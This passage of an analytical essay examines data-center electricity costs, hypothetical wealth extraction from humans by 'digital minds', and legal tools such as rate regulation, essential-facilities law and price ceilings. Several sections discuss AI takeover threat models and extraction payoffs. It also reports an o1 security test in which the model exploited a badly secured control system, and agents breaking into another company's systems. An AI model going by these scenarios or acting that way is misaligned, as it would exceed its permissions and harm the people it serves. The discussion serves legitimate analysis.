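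Prices are due to fall in at least one state. Alabama Power has asked to cut its rates by 160 million dollars in 2027, mainly because it expects more revenue from data centers, according to Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*. The cut would average 100 dollars for each of 1.6 million customers, though businesses will presumably get more than households. Life:Powered campaigns on energy policy and favors data-center growth, and the explanation for the cut comes from the utility itself. Capacity prices also fell in 2026 in the area run by MISO, the grid operator to the west of PJM.

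### Fuel, storms and old equipment

Electricity was becoming more expensive before data centers grew quickly. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) answers its title question with "Mostly not. Yet." It cites federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) figures showing that average household electricity prices rose by about 20 percent between 2021 and 2024. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation.

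In 2025 household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. In Virginia they rose by more than 13 percent in about a year, according to EIA data that Fortune reported in July 2026. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* attributes higher prices to several causes besides demand, including fuel costs, government mandates, disaster recovery and protecting the grid from bad weather. Google.org, the charitable arm of one of the largest owners of data centers, supported the review.

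About 70 percent of American transmission lines and power transformers are at least 25 years old, and utilities spent 50 percent more on transmission and distribution in 2023 than in 2019, according to T&D World's *Columbia Study*. Utilities would have to replace old equipment even without new data centers. But data centers compete for the same transformers and construction crews, so they may make the replacements more expensive.

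Winter weather distorts short comparisons. Monitoring Analytics reported that PJM's wholesale costs were 75.5 percent higher in the first three months of 2026, which included Winter Storm Fern, than a year earlier. Over the first six months, the increase was 50 percent. Looking only at the winter months could easily lead someone to blame data centers for cost increases caused by gas prices.

### Data centers as rival bidders

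Data centers can usually outbid households because electricity is a small part of their costs. Suppose an AI chip costs 30,000 dollars, lasts five years, and uses one kilowatt including cooling. The chip costs 6,000 dollars a year, and its electricity costs about 700 dollars a year at 80 dollars per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about 10 percent, so a profitable data center would keep running.

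A household that spends 5 percent of its income on electricity would have to spend another 5 percent. About a third of American households already spend more than 5 percent, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Households can't cut back much in the short run, so most of the adjustment has to come from new supply.

Some data centers could use less electricity when demand peaks by moving work elsewhere or delaying it. The Cornell researchers found that cutting data centers' use during 22 peak hours a year could reduce the need for expensive upgrades. A data center that stopped for those hours would lose about 0.25% of its running time.

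The increases so far are much too small to drain anyone's wealth. For a household that spends 5 percent of its income on electricity, a 9 percent rise, the worst case in the Brattle model, would cost less than half a percent of income. Larger increases could follow. According to Hammer, Virginia's legislative auditors projected in 2024 that unconstrained data-center growth could add 14 to 37 dollars a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

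When data centers push up capacity prices, most of the money goes to the owners of existing power plants, much as the solar company's bid enriched the owner of the better wheat field. People who own shares in power companies get some of it back. Unlike land, power plants can be built, so high profits should attract new ones and eventually bring prices down. If digital minds owned both the plants and the data centers, the charges they paid would stay among them, and the charges households paid would pass permanently from humans to digital minds.

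American households also have political power that data centers lack. Governors backed PJM's price cap because their voters pay the bills, and data centers were a major issue in the November 2026 elections. Several states now set special terms for very large customers, and seven technology companies have pledged to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. If digital minds could vote and bought electricity, they might support a price cap too. But the cap left PJM short of reserves, and in a severe shortage officials would have to decide whether to cut off homes or data centers.

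## Whether digital majorities would bother to squeeze humans

Data center owners raised some household power bills as a side effect of buying electricity that households also needed. Digital minds could make food expensive in the same way, or they could do it on purpose.

### Three motives

In *deliberate extraction*, digital minds act together to move human wealth into their own hands by charging high prices. Governments did the same with salt. In *ordinary profit-seeking*, each seller charges whatever earns it the most and has no plan for humans as a group. The language models that kept prices high in pricing experiments did this. In *indifference*, digital minds bid for land and energy for their own purposes and make food expensive as a side effect, even if they sell humans nothing.

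Extraction and profit-seeking depend on how much humans own, because a seller can't take more than its customers have. But a solar company that is indifferent to humans would offer the same 5,000 dollars a year for a wheat field whether the people who eat the wheat were rich or poor. As humans get poorer, digital minds therefore gain less by squeezing them for money but can outbid them more easily.

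Even a tiny human share of the economy might be enough to interest a seller. If eight billion people each spent $1,530 a year on food, the total would be about $12 trillion, and a seller with 1 percent of that market would take in about $122 billion. If all food prices doubled and demand had an elasticity of 0.3, the seller's revenue would rise by about $76 billion. The seller would want that money even if the digital economy were a million times larger than the human one, unless it could earn more by using its farms and machines for something else.

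### What extraction would earn

Deliberate extraction has costs that profit-seeking doesn't. Digital minds would have to agree on a plan and stop each other from undercutting it. They would have to guard the supply. They might also trust each other less afterward, and so invest less. The net gain is

net gain = xH − F − tD

where H is human wealth, x is the fraction of it that digital minds take, F is the cost of coordination and enforcement, D is digital wealth, and t is the fraction of D that lost trust destroys.

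Suppose humans own 500 trillion dollars, roughly what the world's households own today, and their wealth stays at that level while the digital economy grows. Extraction takes 80 percent of human wealth, or 400 trillion dollars. Coordination and enforcement cost 10 trillion dollars, and lost trust destroys 0.1 percent of digital wealth. These cost figures are made up, since nobody has measured them.

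| Human share of all wealth | Digital wealth (trillions) | Lost trust (trillions) | Net gain (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $0.5 | $389.5 |
| 10% | $4,500 | $4.5 | $385.5 |
| 1% | $49,500 | $49.5 | $340.5 |
| 0.1% | $499,500 | $499.5 | −$109.5 |
| 0.01% | $4,999,500 | $4,999.5 | −$4,609.5 |

Extraction stops being profitable once humans own less than about 0.13 percent of all wealth. The amount taken is the same in every row, but the cost of lost trust rises as the human share falls. If extraction didn't damage trust among digital minds, it would earn them 390 trillion dollars however rich they became.

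The human share could also fall because humans lose their wealth. If total wealth stayed at 1,000 trillion dollars, a new round of extraction would stop being profitable once humans had about 14 trillion dollars left. That is about 1,700 dollars each, a little more than a year's food costs. Digital minds that had already paid to set up the scheme could profitably take even more.

The table also treats digital minds as a single group. Suppose humans own 0.01 percent of all wealth, and a faction with 1 percent of digital wealth carries out the extraction alone. It gains 400 trillion dollars, spends 10 trillion, and loses only about 50 trillion from reduced trust, for a net gain of 340 trillion. Other digital minds lose almost 5,000 trillion, so they would have good reason to stop the faction if they could.

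### Law, trade and retirement

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. In a 2009 essay quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects "retirement income" to buy humans a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

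*The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated brains that might double in size every month or so. Humans there earn almost nothing by working, but those who own shares or land benefit from the growth. People without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

Shared law would protect a human's title to land or shares, but it wouldn't limit the price of bread. A retiree who can no longer afford to live in one country can move to another, but humans couldn't do this if digital minds dominated everywhere. Hanson's argument therefore counts against a price squeeze only if human investments grow at least as fast as the cost of necessities.

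Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on wages, also expects peaceful coexistence. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that no single AI will become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. AIs with goals unlike ours would instead seek legal rights, get jobs and trade. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become smarter than everyone else without trying to seize power.

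Barnett objected the same month, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, that "disempowerment" could describe a world in which humans received less than 1 percent of all income but lived very well. According to another comment in that discussion, many social scientists think war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade does.

AI would arguably become safer once it no longer needs human workers, though it may still want the land that feeds them. Mine owners evicted strikers because they needed the mines to run, and an AI that doesn't need human workers would have no strikes to break.

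Barnett based his claim that AIs would obey the law on dozens of hours of testing GPT-4, which he found more law-abiding and ethical than many people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a less reassuring OpenAI evaluation from 2026, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Those agents owned nothing they could lose by breaking the law.

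In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs are now in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. To change this, they propose giving AIs contract and property rights, which would let both sides build up a long series of small, profitable trades. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive people.

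Suppose an AI gains 10 a year from trading with humans and could gain 50 once by attacking them. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, continued trade is worth about 200 today, so it keeps trading. If it gains only 2 a year from trade, continued trade is worth about 40, so it attacks.

When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would end up owning everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. People who live on savings have only their money to offer. The rights they propose could prevent a war, but people could still spend all their money on food.

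### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AIs would respect human property even if humans had no useful skills, because any AI that helped make theft normal might be the next victim. In Daniel Filan's interview *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he gives the example of Alaska, where property is worth perhaps a trillion dollars in total. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and divide that property among themselves, but they don't, partly because owners everywhere would start to worry about their own property.

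Digital minds would also worry about price squeezes if newer models kept replacing older ones. An obsolete model might have savings but no work, which would put it in the same position as a human. Even the most capable minds might leave humans alone, because squeezing them could make weaker minds feel threatened and refuse to work for the stronger ones or demand higher pay.

Filan doubts that this fear would protect humans. Digital minds might take property only from those who produce nothing, or keep upgrading old models so that none became obsolete. He also worries that one successful theft would encourage others. If 200 AIs decided independently and each had a 0.5 percent chance of attempting a theft, the chance that at least one tried would be 63 percent. Assadi replies that other AIs might police the thieves, but agrees that a chain reaction is possible.

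Seizing property can disrupt production. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell 80 percent and the grain harvest 40 percent after the Bolsheviks took over Russia's factories and land, though a world war and a civil war caused part of that collapse. The seizures also affected people whose work the country needed. Taking shares from people who don't work would disrupt production much less.

Assadi also points out that conquerors have often left some property alone. Spain, for example, made the Aztec royal family nobles because that made Mexico easier to govern. These cases suggest that owners are safer when they are useful to whoever could rob them. But digital minds might not need human nobles, and the cases give little evidence about how owners fare when they aren't useful.

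### A small cost to minds that do not care

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers a different argument, that superintelligent AIs would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, less than a billionth, so the AI would give up only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's 170-billion-dollar fortune is about 77 dollars. Arnault could afford to send you 77 dollars, but he won't unless he wants to.

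Being rich doesn't add to the costs of extraction. If an AI had no use for humans and faced no resistance or loss of trust, it would take even a billionth of its income from them. Yudkowsky makes this argument about minds that don't care about people, and doesn't claim that Arnault never gives money away.

The usual reply is that an AI would need to care about humans only slightly to spare them. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its income for humans could leave Earth in sunlight. In the discussion of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that the question is how many more resources an AI would gain by killing humans. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, rather than 99 or 1 percent.

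Giving up a billionth of their resources might not be enough to spare humans while the digital economy was still mostly on Earth. Cropland covers about an eighth of the world's ice-free land, so digital minds that wanted all the ice-free land would give up far more than a billionth by leaving the cropland to humans. Humans would therefore need more goodwill from digital minds early on, before those minds could use resources in space. A mind that cared slightly about people might also prefer to scan them and run them as software, which would probably require less land than feeding their bodies.

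Shulman and Bostrom argue that generosity could work out well for both humans and digital minds. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans the rest. If the goal is the greatest total well-being, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so large.

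Caring about everyone's well-being might lead a digital mind to give humans nothing. The energy that sustains one human could sustain many digital minds, so a mind that wanted only the greatest total well-being would use it for digital minds, provided their lives were about as good. A digital mind might still leave something for humans if it was unsure of its moral views or wanted to keep an agreement.

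### Selection among digital minds

Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building AIs that pursue goals relentlessly, because easygoing ones can't solve the hardest problems and earn less money. He cites a security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly secured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. The test is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that AIs will want unlimited land or money.

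Competition could favor minds that keep everything for themselves, but its effect might be slow. Suppose two groups of digital minds each earn 20 percent a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other gives 1 percent of its income to humans and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows at 19.8 percent. The generous group's wealth relative to the other's would take about 415 years to halve, or more than 41,000 years if it gave away only 0.01 percent. Faster growth would shorten both times.

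Lo and Zhao model a stronger kind of selection. In their model, some AI copies help humans, while others spend all their resources on making more copies. Occasionally a fault disables every copy that shares the same software, and humans then repair the ones that helped them. If humans always recognize the helpers and give them no other reward, selection favors a helping share of

p/c − (1 − p)a

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the chance of a fault in each cycle of training and use, c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping costs, and a is the AI's ability to repair itself, relative to what humans can do for it.

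In Lo and Zhao's theoretical model, 20 percent of AI copies help humans if AI can't repair itself, faults occur in 2 percent of cycles, and helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. None help once AI's own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what humans provide. Even without self-repair, helping requires humans to tell helpers from other copies correctly at least 86 percent of the time. Lo and Zhao did not test the model on real AI populations. A digital majority would probably maintain its own power stations and computers, so helping humans would no longer protect it.

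Restraint in buying land would also require wide cooperation among digital firms. If 999 firms decided not to bid for farmland but one large firm kept bidding, farmers would still have to match its offers.

### Prices, taxes and seizure

If digital minds controlled the government, a tax on human wealth would be simpler than a price squeeze because nobody would have to monopolize food. A 2 percent yearly tax would halve a fortune in about 34 years if its owner spent all the returns. According to Assadi, the Mongols once planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn their farms into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

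High prices would be more useful to digital minds that controlled production but not the government. Humans might still have most of the votes, or a constitution might forbid special taxes on them. Individual sellers would also prefer high prices to taxes, because they could keep the money.

A price squeeze would also alarm other digital minds less than a seizure would, because everyone would keep their legal rights. An obsolete model doesn't eat, so it would have little to fear from expensive food. Expensive electricity would worry it more, though it could run more slowly or shut down for a while. Digital minds' fear of being the next to have their property seized could therefore discourage open theft but leave high food prices as a safer way to take human wealth. This argument assumes that digital minds are choosing how to take that wealth, which they would not be if they were merely outbidding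 humans for land.

Thomas Jefferson deliberately used trade and debt to acquire land. In 1803 he wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that the government would expand its trade with American Indians and be glad to see influential ones run into debt. When their debts exceeded what they could pay, he wrote, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands." Two years later the Choctaw gave up about 4 million acres for a yearly payment and $50,500, of which $48,000 went to pay their debts to traders and some claims for damaged property.

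The Choctaw sold some of their land, but that did not protect the rest. At President Andrew Jackson's urging, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and the government forced most of the Choctaw out of Mississippi over the next few years. Assadi thinks such removals were a mistake even on selfish grounds, because they gave tribes farther west reason to fight rather than trade. The United States took most of those tribes' land too.

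## Utility rate regulation and access to essential facilities

A price squeeze is possible only where sellers can legally charge high prices, and for some necessities they cannot. Many American households buy electricity from a company with no local competitor. Under *utility rate regulation*, a state commission decides what that company may charge. Competition law offers a weaker protection, the *essential-facilities doctrine*, under which courts sometimes order the owner of a bottleneck, such as the only bridge into a city, to let rivals use it.

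### Why the law limits some prices

In the 1870s, grain from much of the Midwest passed through 14 warehouses in Chicago on its way east. Nine firms ran the warehouses and agreed on storage prices each year. When Illinois set a maximum price, the warehouse owners Ira Munn and George Scott argued that the state was taking their property. The US Supreme Court sided with Illinois in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on an old English rule about wharves, which held that people who use their property in a way that affects the public must accept public control of it. If legislators abused this power, he wrote, "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts." If digital minds owned the essential facilities and held most of the votes, they could elect legislators who would remove the price limits.

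Courts later allowed price regulation only for a short list of businesses, until the Supreme Court held in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) that a state may regulate prices in any industry if it has a reasonable purpose. But the law in that case set a minimum price for milk to help dairy farmers, and Leo Nebbia was a grocer who had sold milk below that price. A legislature that answered to digital minds that produced food could use the same power to ban the sale of food at low prices.

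Regulators also needed to know how low they could set a price. Since 1898 courts had required them to allow a return on the "fair value" of a company's property. This was circular, because a utility's value depends on the prices it can charge. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the company estimated that replacing its property would cost 97 million dollars. The commission instead used what the company had spent, less depreciation, or about 34 million dollars, and allowed a return of 6.5 percent a year. The Supreme Court accepted this, holding that investors should earn about what they could on investments of similar risk, enough for the company to keep attracting capital.

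The rule also protects sellers from hold-up. A company can't move its pipes elsewhere once they are laid, so without some guaranteed return, a regulator could cut prices until they barely covered running costs, and no company would invest in new pipes.

### Setting a regulated price

Under *cost-of-service regulation*, a commission first works out how much money the utility may collect in a year:

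revenue = operating costs + allowed return × rate base

The *rate base* is what the utility has invested in plants and lines, less depreciation. Operating costs include fuel, wages, taxes and each year's depreciation. A utility with operating costs of 500 million dollars a year, a rate base of 2.5 billion and an allowed return of 8 percent may collect 700 million a year.

The commission then divides that sum among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, often according to how much each class uses when demand peaks, since the utility has to build enough capacity to meet that peak.

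Suppose 500,000 households together use 1,000 megawatts at the peak, businesses use another 1,000, and a data center that will use 500 needs a new $300 million line. The line costs $40 million in its first year: $24 million for the return on investment, $10 million for depreciation over 30 years and $6 million for upkeep.

| Who pays for the line | Data center | Businesses | Households | Each household, per year |
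|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by peak demand | $8 million | $16 million | $16 million | $32 |
| The data center alone | $40 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Everyone, but the data center never opens | nothing | $20 million | $20 million | $40 |

The data center would also help pay for the utility's older plants and lines, so households could still come out ahead in the first case, but not in the last.

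### Known failures

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that a utility whose allowed return exceeds its cost of capital gains by building more than it needs. If investors require 6 percent and the commission allows 8, a new 100-million-dollar line earns the owners 2 million dollars a year more than they require. The utility might make the line unnecessary by paying customers 5 million dollars a year to use less power at peak times, but that would earn the owners nothing. Early attempts to detect such overbuilding gave mixed results.

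There is better evidence that allowed returns are too high. Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis studied American rate cases going back to the 1980s. Over that period, interest rates fell much further than the returns commissions allowed. They estimate that the average return to shareholders is 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points too high, a wide range because economists disagree about what return investors need. The excess costs customers about 7 billion dollars a year. They also found that an extra percentage point of allowed return increases new investment by about 5 percent, as Averch and Johnson predicted.

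A company that can pass on its costs has little reason to reduce them. Steve Cicala (2015) compared American power plants that left cost-of-service regulation with similar plants that stayed under it. Coal costs at the deregulated plants fell by 12 percent relative to those at the others.

Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate, which economists call *regulatory capture*. In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates gave about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state house, who pushed through a bailout worth over $1 billion in 2019. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering in 2023. FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo just before he became head of the state's utility commission. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died before his trial. Bribery is probably rare, but utilities bring far more lawyers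 and experts to rate cases than households do.

The division of costs among customer classes is hard to check because no formula can determine who caused a shared cost. In 2025, Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings about data centers. They argued that utilities compete for data centers by offering discounted contracts, often secret, and have a reason to recover the discounts from other customers.

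### Tariffs for large customers

A *tariff* is the published list of prices and terms on which a utility serves a class of customers. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators overrode technology companies' objections and approved one for new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts from the utility AEP Ohio. These data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including four years in which they build up to full use. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio's pending requests from data centers then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that developers had not been serious about many of them.

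A line lasts much longer than such a contract. If the data center in the earlier example closed after 12 years, customers would still have to pay off 180 million dollars of the line's cost.

Virginia's commission created a similar class for customers of Dominion Energy that need at least 25 megawatts. From 2027 they must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60 percent of the generating capacity. In 2025 Oregon's legislature required a separate class for data centers above 20 megawatts. The same year, Texas passed a law that makes customers above 75 megawatts pay for grid studies and lets the grid operator cut them off before households in an emergency.

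### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centers, pay for all the grid upgrades those centers require, and keep paying even if they don't use the electricity. They also promised to share backup generators during shortages where possible. President Trump's proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) described the pledge as a guarantee that data centers will not raise household electricity costs.

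Nobody can enforce that guarantee. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* notes that the White House announced no audits, no penalties and no method for judging whether a company has covered its costs. Mondaq's *White House's "BYOG" Policy Creates Opportunities* adds that the pledge doesn't specify how long the commitments last.

More than 200 additional utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July, according to the White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). The 23 governors who signed promised only to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." The White House credits the pledge with savings such as $1.4 billion over 15 years for NiSource customers in Indiana. Much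 of the savings is projected and depends on contracts between utilities and data centers, which are binding, unlike the pledge.

North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, made the same distinction when Duke Energy signed. According to WHQR's *Attorney General calls on Duke Energy to commit to data center protections* (2026), he asked the company to put its promise into a tariff approved by the state commission, because only that would bind the company. Duke replied that large customers would cover their costs with or without such a tariff.

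### Federal orders and the December 2026 law

American states regulate retail electricity prices, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale prices and interstate transmission. A data center affects all three, so state and federal regulators often disagree about who should act.

In December 2025 FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to write rules for data centers that connect directly to a power plant. A plant that switches to serving such a customer must pay for any network upgrades the switch requires, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). The data center must also pay for some grid services even when it draws no power from the grid, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. On June 18, 2026, FERC told all the regional grid operators it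 oversees to show that their rules for large customers are adequate or propose new rules, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

FERC has limited its own reach, though. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let PJM cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

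Congress also considered two bills, one of which, the Ratepayer Protection Act, passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September. According to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*, it would have made state regulators consider charging new data centers of 100 megawatts or more the full cost of the upgrades they need, but states could have refused. Senator Martin Heinrich objected that this was too weak, and the bill stalled in the Senate.

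The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, goes further. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that it requires data centers to pay for new generation and transmission. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* is more cautious about the version the Senate passed, reporting that FERC must establish financial protections covering data centers above 20 megawatts, which would bear "a larger portion" of the costs. The protections should also keep other customers from paying for projects that fail, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. How much the law helps households will depend largely on the rules FERC writes.

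| Measure, as of December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Nobody |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Nobody, since it stalled in the Senate |
| State tariffs for large customers | The utility, and large customers covered by the tariff |
| FERC's orders to PJM | PJM, its transmission owners, and plants and customers using the new services |
| FERC's June 2026 orders | Regional grid operators, which must defend or change their rules |
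| Affordability and Jobs Act | FERC, and large data centers under the protections it sets |

Even under a strict rule about who pays for new lines, households would still bear some of the costs. In the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, higher wholesale prices caused most of the increase in household costs. The new power plants that companies promised in the pledge could lower those prices, but only if the plants open by the time the data centers do.

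### A duty to deal with rivals

Rate regulation sets the price a customer pays, while the essential-facilities doctrine is meant to give the customer a choice of sellers. The doctrine originated in a 1912 Supreme Court case about the Terminal Railroad Association, a group of railroads that controlled every practical way of taking a train across the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Court let the group keep its bridges and terminals but ordered it to admit other railroads on reasonable terms.

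Some small Midwestern towns wanted to replace a private utility, Otter Tail Power, with their own. The company refused to sell them wholesale power or carry power from other suppliers over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that this refusal was illegal monopolization. A federal commission could settle disputes over the terms of service, so the company couldn't easily get around the ruling by asking for a price the towns couldn't pay.

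A federal appeals court set out the usual test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), after AT&T had refused to connect a long-distance rival to its local telephone networks. The rival must prove that:

1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denied the competitor its use;
4. the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

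A hungry household would fail this test because it doesn't compete with the company that sells it food. The household would need another seller to win access and then offer a lower price.

The Supreme Court made essential-facilities cases much harder to win in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of AT&T complained that Verizon was slow to connect its rivals' customers. The Court said it had never recognized the essential-facilities doctrine, and held that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. It also called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system," because the hope of charging them encourages companies to innovate. American antitrust law punishes some ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, but it lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes.

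European law favors customers more in one respect, since it forbids dominant companies to charge unfair prices. In 2021, for example, the drug company Aspen agreed to cut the European prices of six cancer medicines by an average of 73 percent. Such cases are rare because authorities struggle to prove that a price is unfair.

The leading European case on access is *Bronner* (1998). An Austrian publisher with less than 4 percent of the daily newspaper market wanted to use a much larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rival had to share the network only if it was indispensable, meaning that a second network would be unprofitable even for a newspaper as large as the rival's. The publisher could sell its papers by post or in shops, so it had little chance of meeting this standard.

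In February 2025 the same court limited *Bronner* in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the system work with an app for finding charging stations, and Italy's competition authority had fined it more than 100 million euros. The court held that when a company builds a platform for outsiders to use, refusing access to one of them can be illegal even if the platform isn't indispensable. Google could still refuse if access would endanger security or be technically impossible, and it could ask for a fair payment. A digital company that opened its food-delivery network to outside farms might therefore have to serve all of them, while one that built its network only for itself would still fall under *Bronner*.

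### Access without a regulated price

Suppose a digital company controls the only way to deliver food to a town. Growing a year's food for a household costs 1,200 dollars and delivering it costs 300, but the company charges 6,000. A court then orders it to carry food from a human-owned farm with the same growing costs, but the company can set the delivery fee at 4,800 dollars. The farm has to charge 6,000 to break even, so households pay as much as before, and the company still earns a profit of 4,500 dollars per household. If a regulator limited the fee to 330 dollars, competition could bring the price down to about 1,530.

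New Zealand opened its telephone market in 1989 without creating a regulator to set access prices. The former state monopoly, Telecom, offered to connect its rival Clear to its network at a price that would make up for the profit Telecom lost on each customer who switched. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled that this did not break competition law. In 2001 New Zealand created a telecommunications commissioner who could set access prices.

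American law now offers even less protection against price squeezes. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much for using its lines that they couldn't match its retail prices. The Supreme Court ruled that a company with no antitrust duty to deal with its rivals need not offer them a price that leaves them a profit.

### Regulating digital sellers

A regulator has to know a seller's costs. In the 1920s, American holding companies owned many local utilities and sold them management and engineering services at inflated prices. The utilities counted these payments as operating costs and passed them on to customers, and state regulators couldn't inspect the books of a parent company based elsewhere. In 1935, Congress passed a law that broke up many of the holding companies. A digital utility could inflate its costs in the same way by hiring copies of its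 own manager at enormous salaries. Human auditors would probably need help from digital minds to detect this, and those minds must not share the seller's goals.

One electricity network would be easier to audit than thousands of farms. When an American federal commission had to set prices for individual natural gas producers, it fell so far behind that a 1960 report to President-elect John F. Kennedy estimated the commission would not catch up until 2043, even with three times the staff. Digital auditors could work much faster, but a regulator would still have to decide what each farm's costs should be.

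Prices also depend on whom regulators answer to. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) found that household electricity prices were lower in American states where voters elect utility regulators than in states where politicians appoint them. In November 2025, after a series of rate increases, Georgia's voters replaced two members of the state's utility commission. If most voters were digital minds with shares in the utilities, elections would raise prices instead. Humans might keep control if a constitution let only human customers choose the commissioners, but they would need to adopt that rule while they still had enough votes to pass it.

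If these conditions held, regulation could remove most of a monopolist's markup. It would also prevent a common kind of hold-up, since a settlement that had given up its own power station would still pay a price based on cost. It would do much less to limit rising land and energy prices. Suppose a regulated farm has to rent land for 5,000 dollars per hectare because a solar company will pay that much. The rent is a real cost, so the commission has to let the farm include it in its prices, and each person's wheat costs 354 dollars a year more than at today's rents. Access rules wouldn't help either, because rival farms would pay the same rent.

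By contrast, land that a regulated company already owns stays in the rate base at its original cost under the method in *Hope*, so the rates customers pay don't rise with the land's value. The owner would then want to sell the land to the solar company. American utilities often need a commission's permission to sell property or stop serving customers, and a regulator of digital farms would need the same power.

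*Hope* requires that investors earn about what they could earn elsewhere, which creates a further difficulty in a fast-growing economy. If other investments returned 25 percent a year, the utility with a 2.5-billion-dollar rate base would have to collect 1,125 million dollars instead of 700 million, an increase of 61 percent, even if its operating costs stayed the same. People who owned shares could pay this out of their higher returns, but those without shares would face much higher bills even though nobody had overcharged them. If the commission refused the increase, the utility would struggle to raise money for new plants and lines.

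## Price ceilings on food and fuel

A *price ceiling* is a legal maximum that applies to every seller whatever its costs. A government can therefore announce one overnight, whereas a commission has to study a utility's costs before it can set the utility's rates. Many governments have imposed ceilings when food or fuel suddenly became expensive. Whether a ceiling helps buyers depends mainly on why the price was high.

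### The same ceiling in three markets

Suppose people will buy Q units of a food when the price is

P = 100 − Q

and a single seller produces each unit for 20 dollars. It earns the most by selling 40 units at 60 dollars, a profit of 1,600. If the government sets a ceiling of 40 dollars, the seller no longer gains anything by holding food back. It still makes 20 dollars on each unit, so it sells the 60 units people want at that price and earns 1,200.

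Now suppose digital firms bid up the price of land and energy until the seller could get 50 dollars for what goes into each unit of food. Under the same ceiling, the seller would earn 10 dollars less by producing a unit than by selling the land and energy, so it stops producing food and sells them instead.

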